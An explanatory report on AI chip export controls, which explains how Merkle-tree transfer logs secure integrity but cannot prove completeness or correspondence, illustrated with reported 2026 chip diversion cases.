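# What a tamper-proof log of AI chip transfers can and cannot prove

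## How AI chips change hands, and three things a record of them might prove

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. To enforce the rules, officials need to know where a chip is after it has been sold, often several times, but they have no central register to check.

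One proposal is to build such a register as a transfer log, an append-only record of chips made and of each change of holder. New entries go at the end, and cryptographic checks let others detect any later change to an old one. Such a log is usually called "tamper-proof", but "tamper-evident" would be more accurate, because a person with access to the file can still alter it. How much an export-control agency could learn from the log depends on how chips travel and on who keeps records along the way.

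### From the fab to the data centre

Consider a single accelerator. Nvidia designs it but does not manufacture it. A fab, a factory that prints circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, does that, usually in Taiwan. A packaging company then cuts up the wafer, joins the pieces to memory and tests the result. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained the consequence to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*: most AI chips sold abroad are American designs from foreign factories, so US law enforcement has a much harder time detecting a diversion or stepping in. (Diversion here means the movement of a chip to a place, holder or use that its export authorisation does not allow.)

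In their production records, the fab counts wafers and the packager counts finished chips, so the packager's tally of chips that passed testing is the first firm count of accelerators to track. Little of this information reaches the US government. Fabs do send it quarterly reports on certain chip-design customers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Those reports cover who the customer is, not where each finished chip went.

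After packaging, chips reach data-centre owners by three routes. Some owners buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which mount the chips in servers, often eight to a machine. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. A few large companies, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, handle most distribution, but they rarely sell to the final customer. They supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world.

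Suppose this chip takes the longest route, through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. For each sale, the buyer and seller keep a purchase order and a commercial invoice. Each shipment also has an air waybill or a bill of lading, which lists the contents and the parties, and the carrier keeps tracking data. The destination warehouse writes a receiving report and updates its inventory. If the goods leave from the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must also file the shipment's details in the Automated Export System, which customs and export-control officials can read. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't pass through a US port, so that system has no filing for it.

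Records of a chip's transfers exist, but they are split among the companies that handle it. The server maker knows the distributor, the distributor knows the reseller, and the reseller knows the customer, or at least has a name for the customer. Resale is the least transparent step. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, an analysis by a company that sells data on Chinese firms, notes that third-party dealers may legally sell advanced chips to countries outside the restrictions, and that these resales are often opaque. In October 2026, a reseller in Foshan, China, was openly advertising 80 servers in Malaysia with Nvidia's B300 chips, for delivery to Russia through Hong Kong.

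The operator of the data centre at the end of the chain knows best what is in its racks, but Avellar and Grunewald note that existing US record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Only data centres with "Validated End User" status, a form of advance approval, must keep such logs and report to the US government twice a year.

### What US law asks of sellers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces the controls under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations apply to the first export, to any later re-export from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country. They also apply to products that contain a controlled chip, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), so a chip remains controlled after it is mounted in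 a server.

Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. Sales to countries under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), which include China and Hong Kong, need one. So do sales to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries or in Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for the H200 and weaker chips bound for China and Macau. The agency now reviews those applications case by case, subject to conditions.

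Fabs and packagers have duties before a chip is first sold. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025) requires them to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips. A later BIS notice (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on whether BIS has approved the designer or the packager, or whether the designer meets set criteria for authorisation.

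Nvidia or a server maker is responsible for what happens after a resale only if it had "knowledge", in the legal sense, that the reseller intended to divert the chips. A seller that sees a red flag, such as an order out of proportion to the buyer's business, must inquire, and BIS guidance forbids "self-blinding", for example telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but an arrest requires a Justice Department indictment and usually extradition. Avellar and Grunewald think that following a chip through a foreign company's books may be impractical unless that company's government cooperates.

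BIS finds violations through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations, and "end-use checks", in which officials visit a foreign site to see whether the goods are there. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says these methods catch smugglers, but not enough of them; one estimate is that more than 450,000 advanced chips entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Part of the problem is money. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap. BIS also lacks information. To confirm that the right chips are in a building, an inspector needs a list of which chips should be there, but BIS's figures, which come from licence applications and export filings, are running totals of shipments and do not show what is on the site today.

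### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since widened the controls. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it took effect on publication, on 19 November, before public comment. According to a BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. (An executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in such documents.) As of 5 December, the rule was in force and BIS had posted reporting instructions and answers to common questions. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

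Under the rule, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A resale inside Malaysia that used to produce only private paperwork should now produce a licence application or a report to BIS, if the seller complies. On the day the rule took effect, the Foshan reseller warned its Russian customers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong might no longer be legal to re-export.

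The other main part concerns chips that stay where they are. In 2009 BIS took the position that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully import. The new rule requires a licence when the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it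 works on. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The capacity of linked data centres is added together. Commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

The duty also applies if a data centre that bought its chips for other customers later starts to serve such companies above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. A transfer log would record nothing in these cases, because the chip's holder and address stay the same. It can therefore provide evidence about compliance with the rule's geographical restrictions, but very little about compliance with its restrictions on remote access.

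### A registry, and the case for making it append-only

A chip registry is a central list of serial numbers and owners. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set one up, mainly so that officials can do spot checks. Officials would draw serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald also expect a single list to expose contradictions between companies' reports. They would like it to include re-exports from third countries, but concede that re-exporters and foreign governments may not all cooperate.

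BIS could keep such a list in an ordinary database, but a database shows only its current contents. If an administrator, a bribed employee or an intruder changes a row, the next reader has no way to tell. A reseller whose shipment has disappeared, for example, could have a strong motive to make last year's entry name a different buyer. A foreign ministry that supplies re-export data to a US agency may also want assurance that nobody will secretly edit the data, and so would rival states if, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, these methods one day help to monitor international agreements on AI. An append-only log addresses this concern, typically with a Merkle tree, which reduces the whole list to one short value that outsiders can keep and compare.

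### Integrity, completeness and correspondence

That assurance covers one property of a record, and an export-control agency needs three.

A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed, removed or reordered an entry since its writing. Suppose that a clerk at a distributor mistypes a serial number, notices a week later and overwrites the entry with the right one. Every transfer is now in the log and every entry is true. Integrity has failed all the same, because the history on file is no longer the history that the clerk first wrote. (The proper repair is to append a correction and leave the mistake in place. Readers then take the latest entry for a chip as the current one.)

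A log is *complete* if it records every chip and every transfer that it should. If a factory ships three chips but enters only two, its log is incomplete, even if both entries are accurate and nobody ever alters them.

*Correspondence* means that an entry matches the physical chip, its holder and its location. Suppose a reseller sells a chip to a trading company in Hong Kong and promptly enters the sale, but names a university in Singapore as the buyer. The sale has an entry and no one has altered it, but the entry is false.

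In practice the last two often fail together. A larger example, which the following sections also use, shows how. A factory makes 10,100 accelerators. The log records 10,000 of them as delivered to one data centre, and they do arrive. The other 100 leave the factory with no entry. At this stage the log has integrity and all of its entries correspond to the facts, but it lacks completeness because 100 chips are missing from it.

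Some months later, people take 500 of the logged chips out of the data centre without recording the transfers, so the log is now incomplete in a second way. Its integrity is unchanged, but it has also lost correspondence, because its latest entries for those chips still place them in the data centre.

| | In the data centre according to the log | Actually in the data centre | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
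| After delivery | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| After the removal | 10,000 | 9,500 | 600 |

Someone who counted the chips in the racks would find 500 too few, but would not detect the other 100, which were never in the building and are not on the list.

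## What a Merkle log proves, and why it cannot reveal an omission

Cryptography can secure a log's integrity very well, but it does little for completeness or correspondence. The basic tool is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who keeps a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

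A single hash of the whole log would expose tampering, but a reader would need a copy of the whole log to check one entry. A Merkle tree lets the reader check an entry without that copy. The version below comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2013, set out the formulas, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162) kept them.

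### From four entries to one root

Take a small log about two chips. The packager has entered both, and one of them has since changed hands twice:

- E0: chip 001 made, held by the packager
- E1: chip 002 made, held by the packager
- E2: chip 001 passes from the packager to a server maker
- E3: chip 001 passes from the server maker to a distributor

The operator of the log puts a byte with the value zero (0x00) in front of each entry and hashes the result. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, puts a byte with the value one (0x01) in front of each pair and hashes again, until a single value remains. With H for the hash function and || for joining strings end to end, the steps are:

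```
L0 = H(0x00 || E0)        L1 = H(0x00 || E1)
L2 = H(0x00 || E2)        L3 = H(0x00 || E3)

N01 = H(0x01 || L0 || L1)
N23 = H(0x01 || L2 || L3)

R4 = H(0x01 || N01 || N23)
```

R4 is the root. Editing E1 changes L1, and therefore N01 and the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed pair is called a checkpoint, and outsiders can store it.

The two prefixes prevent a forgery. Without them, N01 would be the hash of the 64 bytes L0 || L1, and a dishonest operator could claim that those 64 bytes were themselves an entry. A fake log with two such entries would have the same root as the real log with four.

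The number of entries in a log is usually not a power of two, so the tree splits the list at the largest power of two below its length. When a fifth entry, E4, arrives, the first four keep their tree, and the new root is H(0x01 || R4 || L4).

### Working the two proofs

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is under a given root. Suppose the server maker wants to show a BIS official, who has stored R4, that its purchase of chip 001 is in the log. It sends the entry E2, the entry's position, and the hashes L3 and N01. The official computes L2 from E2, N23 from L2 and L3, and the root from N01 and N23. If the result equals R4, the entry is in the log. Any other text in place of E2 would produce a different root.

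The official never sees the other three entries, only hashes, which matters to companies that treat their customer lists as secret. (Short, predictable entries need some random data added. Otherwise an official could guess at E3, hash the guess and compare it with L3.)

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose another reader stored the root R3 = H(0x01 || N01 || L2) when the log had three entries. The operator now sends L2, L3 and N01. The reader recomputes R3 from N01 and L2 and compares it with the stored value. The reader then computes N23 from L2 and L3, and R4 from N01 and N23. The same N01 and L2 go into both calculations, so the first three entries must be the same in both logs. If the operator had rewritten E1 in the meantime, the old and new roots would require different values of N01, but the proof contains only one.

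Both proofs stay small as the log grows. An inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, and Laurie and colleagues put the maximum for a consistency proof at one hash more.

| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof, at most | Consistency proof, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hashes (64 bytes) | 3 hashes (96 bytes) |
| 10,000 | 14 hashes (448 bytes) | 15 hashes (480 bytes) |
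| 50,000 | 16 hashes (512 bytes) | 17 hashes (544 bytes) |
| 1,000,000 | 20 hashes (640 bytes) | 21 hashes (672 bytes) |

The third row is more realistic for 10,000 chips, because a chip that changes hands four times has five log entries. The proof is still short with that many entries.

### Split views and witnesses

Both proofs start from a root, and the operator is the one who hands out roots. It could hand different ones to different readers.

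Suppose a crooked operator keeps two versions of the log, which are identical until a reseller sells chip 001. The operator shows BIS a version that names a university in Singapore as the buyer. A trading company in Hong Kong wants evidence of ownership before it pays, so the operator shows it a version that names the company instead. Each reader receives valid inclusion proofs. Every consistency proof also passes, because each version only adds to its own earlier entries. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing methods do not catch such a split view, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

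If the operator shows two readers different versions of the log, they can detect it by comparing their signed checkpoints. If the checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the operator's signatures prove the fraud. If the numbers of entries differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which the operator cannot produce. But BIS and the trading company are unlikely to compare checkpoints. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, makes the general point that "gossip" between readers works only if many of them take part.

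Witnesses compare checkpoints on behalf of all readers. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness receives each new checkpoint, requires a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it signed, and signs the new one only if the proof passes. One honest witness is enough to show that a log is append-only. To rule out split views, readers need signatures from a large enough share of a fixed group. If they accept a checkpoint only with signatures from 10 of 15 witnesses, two conflicting versions would need 20 signatures in total, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would not do.

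When transparency.dev wrote, custodians around the world were running fifteen ArmoredWitness devices, which are small machines dedicated to witnessing. A single team was behind all of them, however, so a corrupt operator might need to win over fewer than five independent parties. A chip log could have more independent witnesses. BIS, an importing country's trade ministry, a chip designer and a rival government would be good choices because they have little reason to collude.

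The work also takes few resources, because witnesses need only checkpoints and proofs. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft internet standard for logs that companies keep on their own premises, requires a company that publishes checkpoints to declare the longest interval between them, so a late checkpoint is a warning. The interval also limits backdating. With daily checkpoints, a clerk can type last March's date into a new entry, but cannot insert it among entries logged more than about a day ago, because witnesses have already covered that part of the log.

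Mih claims "completeness" for such a log, a word that could mislead a buyer. It means that nobody has removed anything from the sequence the witnesses have covered, which is part of integrity as defined earlier. Witnesses in this scheme never see the entries, so neither they nor anyone relying on their signatures would notice a sale that was never logged.

### Proofs of absence

An operator can also hide an entry that is in the log. If BIS asks for everything on chip 001, the operator can return three genuine entries, each with a valid inclusion proof, and leave out a fourth that records the sale to Hong Kong. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that a log cannot prove that a search has returned every match, so a careful reader downloads all the entries and searches them independently. This is easy with 50,000 short entries, but harder if companies or foreign governments refuse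 to let BIS read them all.

Sorting the tree by serial number instead of by time avoids this problem. The operator can then show that chip 005 is absent by giving inclusion proofs for chips 004 and 006 in neighbouring positions. This works only if the whole list is in order, which someone has to check.

A sparse tree avoids that check by reserving a place for every possible serial number. The hash of a chip's serial number determines its place. With SHA-256 there are 2²⁵⁶ places, far too many to store, but nearly all are empty, and empty branches of the same height share the same hash. The operator therefore has to compute only the branches that contain chips. To show that a chip is absent, the operator proves that its place is empty. A full proof has 256 hashes, but for 10,000 chips all except about 14 belong to empty branches, and the reader can fill those in without the operator's help.

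In a sparse tree that holds the latest entry for each chip, the operator can no longer hide the sale of chip 001 from a search. But a proof that a serial number is absent shows only that the register has no entry for it. The chip may never have been made, or somebody may have made it and never entered it. BIS must also know a serial number to search for it, and it is unlikely to know the numbers of chips that a factory has concealed.

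A proof of absence is more useful once officials have a chip in hand. Suppose customs officers seize a server and read a serial number off one of its chips. A proof of absence against a checkpoint from before the seizure shows that nobody had registered the chip by then, and the factory cannot hide the omission with a backdated entry. The seizure reveals the omission, and the log provides firm evidence of it.

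### Two worlds with the same log

Even a flawless version of any of these designs could not reveal an omission, as two hypothetical worlds show. In world A, the factory from the earlier example makes 10,000 accelerators and logs them all. In world B, it makes 10,100, logs 10,000 of them in exactly the same words and at the same moments, and ships the other 100 without an entry. The two logs are identical to the last byte, with the same root, proofs and witness signatures.

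Now take any check that reads only the log. It might be a simple count, a statistical test or a machine-learning model trained on past smuggling cases. Its input is the same in both worlds, so its result is the same too. If it raises an alarm in world B, it also raises one in world A and accuses an honest factory. If it clears the factory in world A, it clears the smuggler in world B. Write L(w) for the log that world w produces and C for the check:

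L(A) = L(B), and therefore C(L(A)) = C(L(B)).

A randomized check, such as sampling entries, is equally likely to raise an alarm in both worlds. This result does not depend on assumptions about hash functions or computing power, so a stronger hash or a hundred more witnesses would not change it. An official who initially thinks world A is nine times as likely as world B should still think so after reading every entry, because both worlds would have produced the same text. Mih states the same limit for the local log: "it cannot prove a parallel uncommitted history does not exist".

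Some omissions do leave traces in a log. If the log shows a distributor selling a chip but never receiving it, a transfer is missing from the middle of the chain, and any reader can see the gap. A smuggler who wants to stay hidden therefore leaves out every transfer from some point onward or never enters the chip at all, which are the two cases in the example.

Gaps in serial numbers don't reliably reveal omitted chips, because the factory assigns the numbers. If it makes 10,100 chips and logs only 10,000, it can number the other 100 from a separate range so that no gap appears. It can also leave a gap and claim that the missing chips failed testing. An investigator would need the test records to refute that claim, and the log doesn't include them.

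In the example, the 100 unlogged chips don't invalidate any proof. Every inclusion proof for the other 10,000 passes, as does every consistency proof, and a proof of absence for one of the 100 would also be valid. When 500 logged chips are later removed, every proof still passes because their outdated entries remain under the root. The next checkpoint arrives on time, the witnesses sign it, and a reader of the log has no more reason for concern than on the day of delivery.

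To tell the worlds apart, a check needs an input that differs between them, such as the packager's production tally, a count of the racks or a reply from the chip.

### Why certificates on the web escape much of the problem

Certificate Transparency is the best-known success of Merkle logs, and people who propose logs for other things often model them on it. It is meant to expose bad certificates. A certificate is a signed file in which a certification authority, a company or non-profit, vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, a criminal can obtain a certificate for a bank's website and impersonate the bank.

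The two-worlds argument also applies here. An authority can sign a certificate without logging it, and the logs will look the same as if the certificate did not exist. The system works despite this because of how browsers and website owners behave.

In 2026 it works roughly as follows. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends a near-copy, the precertificate, to several logs. Each log replies with a signed timestamp, and the authority embeds these timestamps in the finished certificate. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two different logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two separate organisations must run those logs. A certificate without the timestamps does not break Google's rules for authorities, but Chrome refuses to validate it. A certificate that skipped the logs can therefore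 exist, but it is useless against anyone with an up-to-date copy of Chrome. (If a copy has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs, it stops enforcing the requirement.)

This check uses something outside the log. The website has to present its certificate on each new connection, and the browser looks for the timestamps then. An H100 goes through no comparable check and runs the same calculations whether or not anyone has logged it, unless its makers build it to require a log entry first.

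A timestamp is only a promise to log the certificate. The security company Hardenize points out that an authority and two log operators could in theory collude to produce a certificate that has valid timestamps but never becomes public. Chrome has audited timestamps since March 2021, according to Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required authorities to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. Before that, logging within 24 hours was only a recommendation.

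*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, planned to shut down its logs of the original 2013 type on 28 February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists their successors, Sycamore and Willow, which follow a newer design. Let's Encrypt splits them by time period so that no single log grows without limit.

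A larger change would merge the certificate with its log entry. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which an authority certifies a website by adding an entry to its own log. Other organisations check that the log is append-only and sign it. The certificate contains those signatures and an inclusion proof, or in a shorter form just the proof. According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), an authority using this scheme cannot issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree. By February 2026, Google was testing the method on live traffic with the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced a new authority that will issue these certificates at scale. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić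 (2026) expects them to be in production by roughly the end of 2027.

This is possible only because a certificate is data, so it can include the proof of logging, and a browser can compare it with its log entry bit by bit. A chip is a physical object, and its entry is a line of text with a serial number and some names. A fab can finish the chip even if no log exists, and a smuggler can move it without changing the entry.

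In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues extend the method of Certificate Transparency to supply chains in general, and say it can also carry statements about hardware. A supplier signs a statement about a product, and a log registers it and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. An honest data centre could refuse any chip without a receipt, much as Chrome refuses a certificate without timestamps, but buyers of smuggled chips will take them without one. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not stop dishonest issuers, but only holds them accountable for what they have stated. It therefore cannot hold a factory accountable for a chip that the factory never entered in the log.

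Website owners supply the last part of the web's protection, because they know which certificates they requested and a stranger reading the logs does not. A bank can watch the logs for its own name, or pay someone to do so, and complain when a certificate appears that it never requested. According to transparency.dev, this reading of entries is arguably the most important check, since the proofs alone cannot show that a logged entry is false.

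Some of this would carry over to chips. If a reseller enters a false sale to a university in Singapore, and the university watches the log, it will find a purchase it never made. A shell company set up to pose as the buyer would not complain. If a sale is never recorded, there is no entry for anyone to object to, and the buyer and seller, who know about it, both want it to stay hidden.

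## How real diversions get past accurate-looking records

During 2026, journalists, customs officers and prosecutors described several cases in which advanced AI chips went, or may have gone, to places that US rules forbid. No shared transfer log covered these chips, but the public accounts are detailed enough to work out what a perfect log (a Merkle log with honest witnesses in which every proof passes) would have shown. In none of these cases would anyone have needed to alter an old entry, so the cases did not depend on a failure of integrity, the property that cryptography secures best.

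The cases also differ in how much anyone has established.

| Case | Status in early December 2026 | Property that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabyte servers reportedly in Shanghai | Press report; Gigabyte confirms that it shipped the servers to Malaysia | Completeness, and then correspondence |
| Servers seized in Malaysia | Customs found the goods; nobody has publicly proved who was responsible | Correspondence |
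| Super Micro | One guilty plea; another defendant denies the charges | Completeness and correspondence |
| Megaspeed's stock | Criminal investigation without public charges; the company denies smuggling | In dispute |
| 917 servers in Singapore | Unproven charges | Depends on the facts |
| Renting computing power | Generally lawful until November 2026 | None |

### Servers that moved on without an entry

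On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips were in a Shanghai data centre. Two Chinese companies had installed them, according to Free Malaysia Today's version of the report, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte made one of the systems, which contained 72 chips.

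Three days later, Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers to servers it shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters report. Gigabyte said the servers should not be in Shanghai and that it could not explain how they got there. It did not name the customer.

Gigabyte's statement shows that it sent servers with those serial numbers to Malaysia. The evidence that they are now in Shanghai comes from documents, which can list equipment that their owner does not have. In its statement, Gigabyte gave no reason to think that these documents do so, but it also didn't say who moved the servers.

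Suppose every company in the chain up to Gigabyte had used a perfect log. It would show the packager making the chips, Gigabyte receiving them, and the Malaysian customer taking delivery in late 2025, with no entries after that. For about a year, anyone who looked up the chips would have found the Malaysian customer listed as their holder, with a valid inclusion proof, whether or not the customer had kept the servers. If the servers did go to Shanghai, somebody left at least one transfer out of the log, and its latest entry was out of date.

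Once the serial numbers surfaced, the log would have let BIS look up the customer without Gigabyte's help. Gigabyte said that no US officials or Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. The log would not have saved much time, because Gigabyte needed only a weekend to find the customer in its own records. But a less candid seller could not have replaced the customer's name in the log after the news broke. Officials could also have listed everything else the customer had received. Gigabyte believed it had sent the same customer more small shipments after the server that Bloomberg traced, and officials could have looked for those next.

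The alarm came from paperwork in China, and Reuters found more in Chinese central bank records. These list up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang, the founder of the Singapore company Megaspeed, had used to raise financing. Much of it was listed at the same Shanghai data centre. A borrower has some reason to tell a lender about its servers, but no reason to enter them in a log that US officials can read.

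Before the servers left, Gigabyte had relied on the written assurances it requires from customers that they will not divert servers. A log could store the hash of such an assurance to help prove later that the customer gave it. That proof might matter in a lawsuit, but it would not stop the servers from leaving Malaysia.

Smaller shipments have followed similar routes for years. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the US research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of a single AI server. Kondi used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. A transfer missing from one record may therefore appear in another, but someone has to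 compare them. The study counts only chips that the documents name, so Kondi thinks it almost certainly understates the true volume.

### A false description at the border

Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export powerful AI chips of US origin or to send them through the country. On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers containing such chips. The servers were due to go on to another Asian country and were listed in the paperwork as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

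On 15 October, officers found another 30 servers in the same zone, this time declared as "electric components", according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report. The customs department believes one syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

The evidence is firmer here than in the Shanghai case because officials had both the declaration and the servers. It is less certain who was responsible. After each seizure, customs called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment to assist the investigation, but officials did not disclose the chips' origin or destination.

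If a freight forwarder falsely declared servers to customs as "72 computer components" and copied the declaration into a tamper-proof log, the log would permanently preserve that description, along with proof that nobody had changed it. A better-designed log would require a serial number for every chip. A forwarder who wanted to hide the servers would then probably make no entry, and the log would continue to show them with their previous holder.

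The officers could not have used the log to choose which boxes to open, but once they had opened them, they could have traced each serial number to the last recorded holder, where an investigator would want to start. They could not have learned from the log how many other shipments had got through. The figure of five attempts doesn't show this either, because it includes only attempts officials know about.

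An entry can also be accurate but too coarse to be useful. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutions acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were a small part of multimillion-dollar contracts that went through companies without the usual credentials. If a log had one entry per contract, an entry for "computing equipment for a laboratory" could be accurate and still conceal a restricted chip. One entry per chip would avoid this if the seller made the entries.

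Buyers can also mislead sellers about what will happen after a sale. In November 2026, Singapore charged an executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The charges are unproven, and even if a court upheld them, a transfer log might contain nothing false about such a purchase. If a buyer gave its real name, took delivery and lied only about whom the servers were for, the log entry for the sale would be true. The lie would be in the end-user statement, a separate document in which a buyer declares who will use the goods.

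### Replicas with the right serial numbers

Officials who do not trust a buyer's paperwork can inspect the goods. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that people connected with the company prepared for such inspections.

In March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls "Company-1" bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of them assembled in the United States. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China, while false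 documents named Company-1 as the end user. They say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

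The defendants then allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors to see. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker allegedly transferred labels and serial-number stickers to some of the same replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

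On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to the Reuters report *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the case. Sun's plea does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang.

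If the allegations are true, a perfect log would have recorded the sales to Company-1 correctly and missed the onward shipments, as in the Gigabyte case. The replicas would also defeat the check that should have exposed the omission. An inspector who compared the log's serial numbers with the stickers in the warehouse would find that they matched, and might then add an entry stating that the servers were present in December 2025. That entry would be false even though an honest official wrote it. Later readers would probably trust it more than anything Company-1 had written, so the log could make the deception more convincing.

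The log would still help the inspector in one way. Its list would come from the manufacturer's sales, so Company-1 could not shorten it by leaving servers out of its own inventory, and would have to present a real server or a replica for each one it had bought. That would make deception more expensive, but the alleged conspirators were evidently willing to pay for thousands of replicas.

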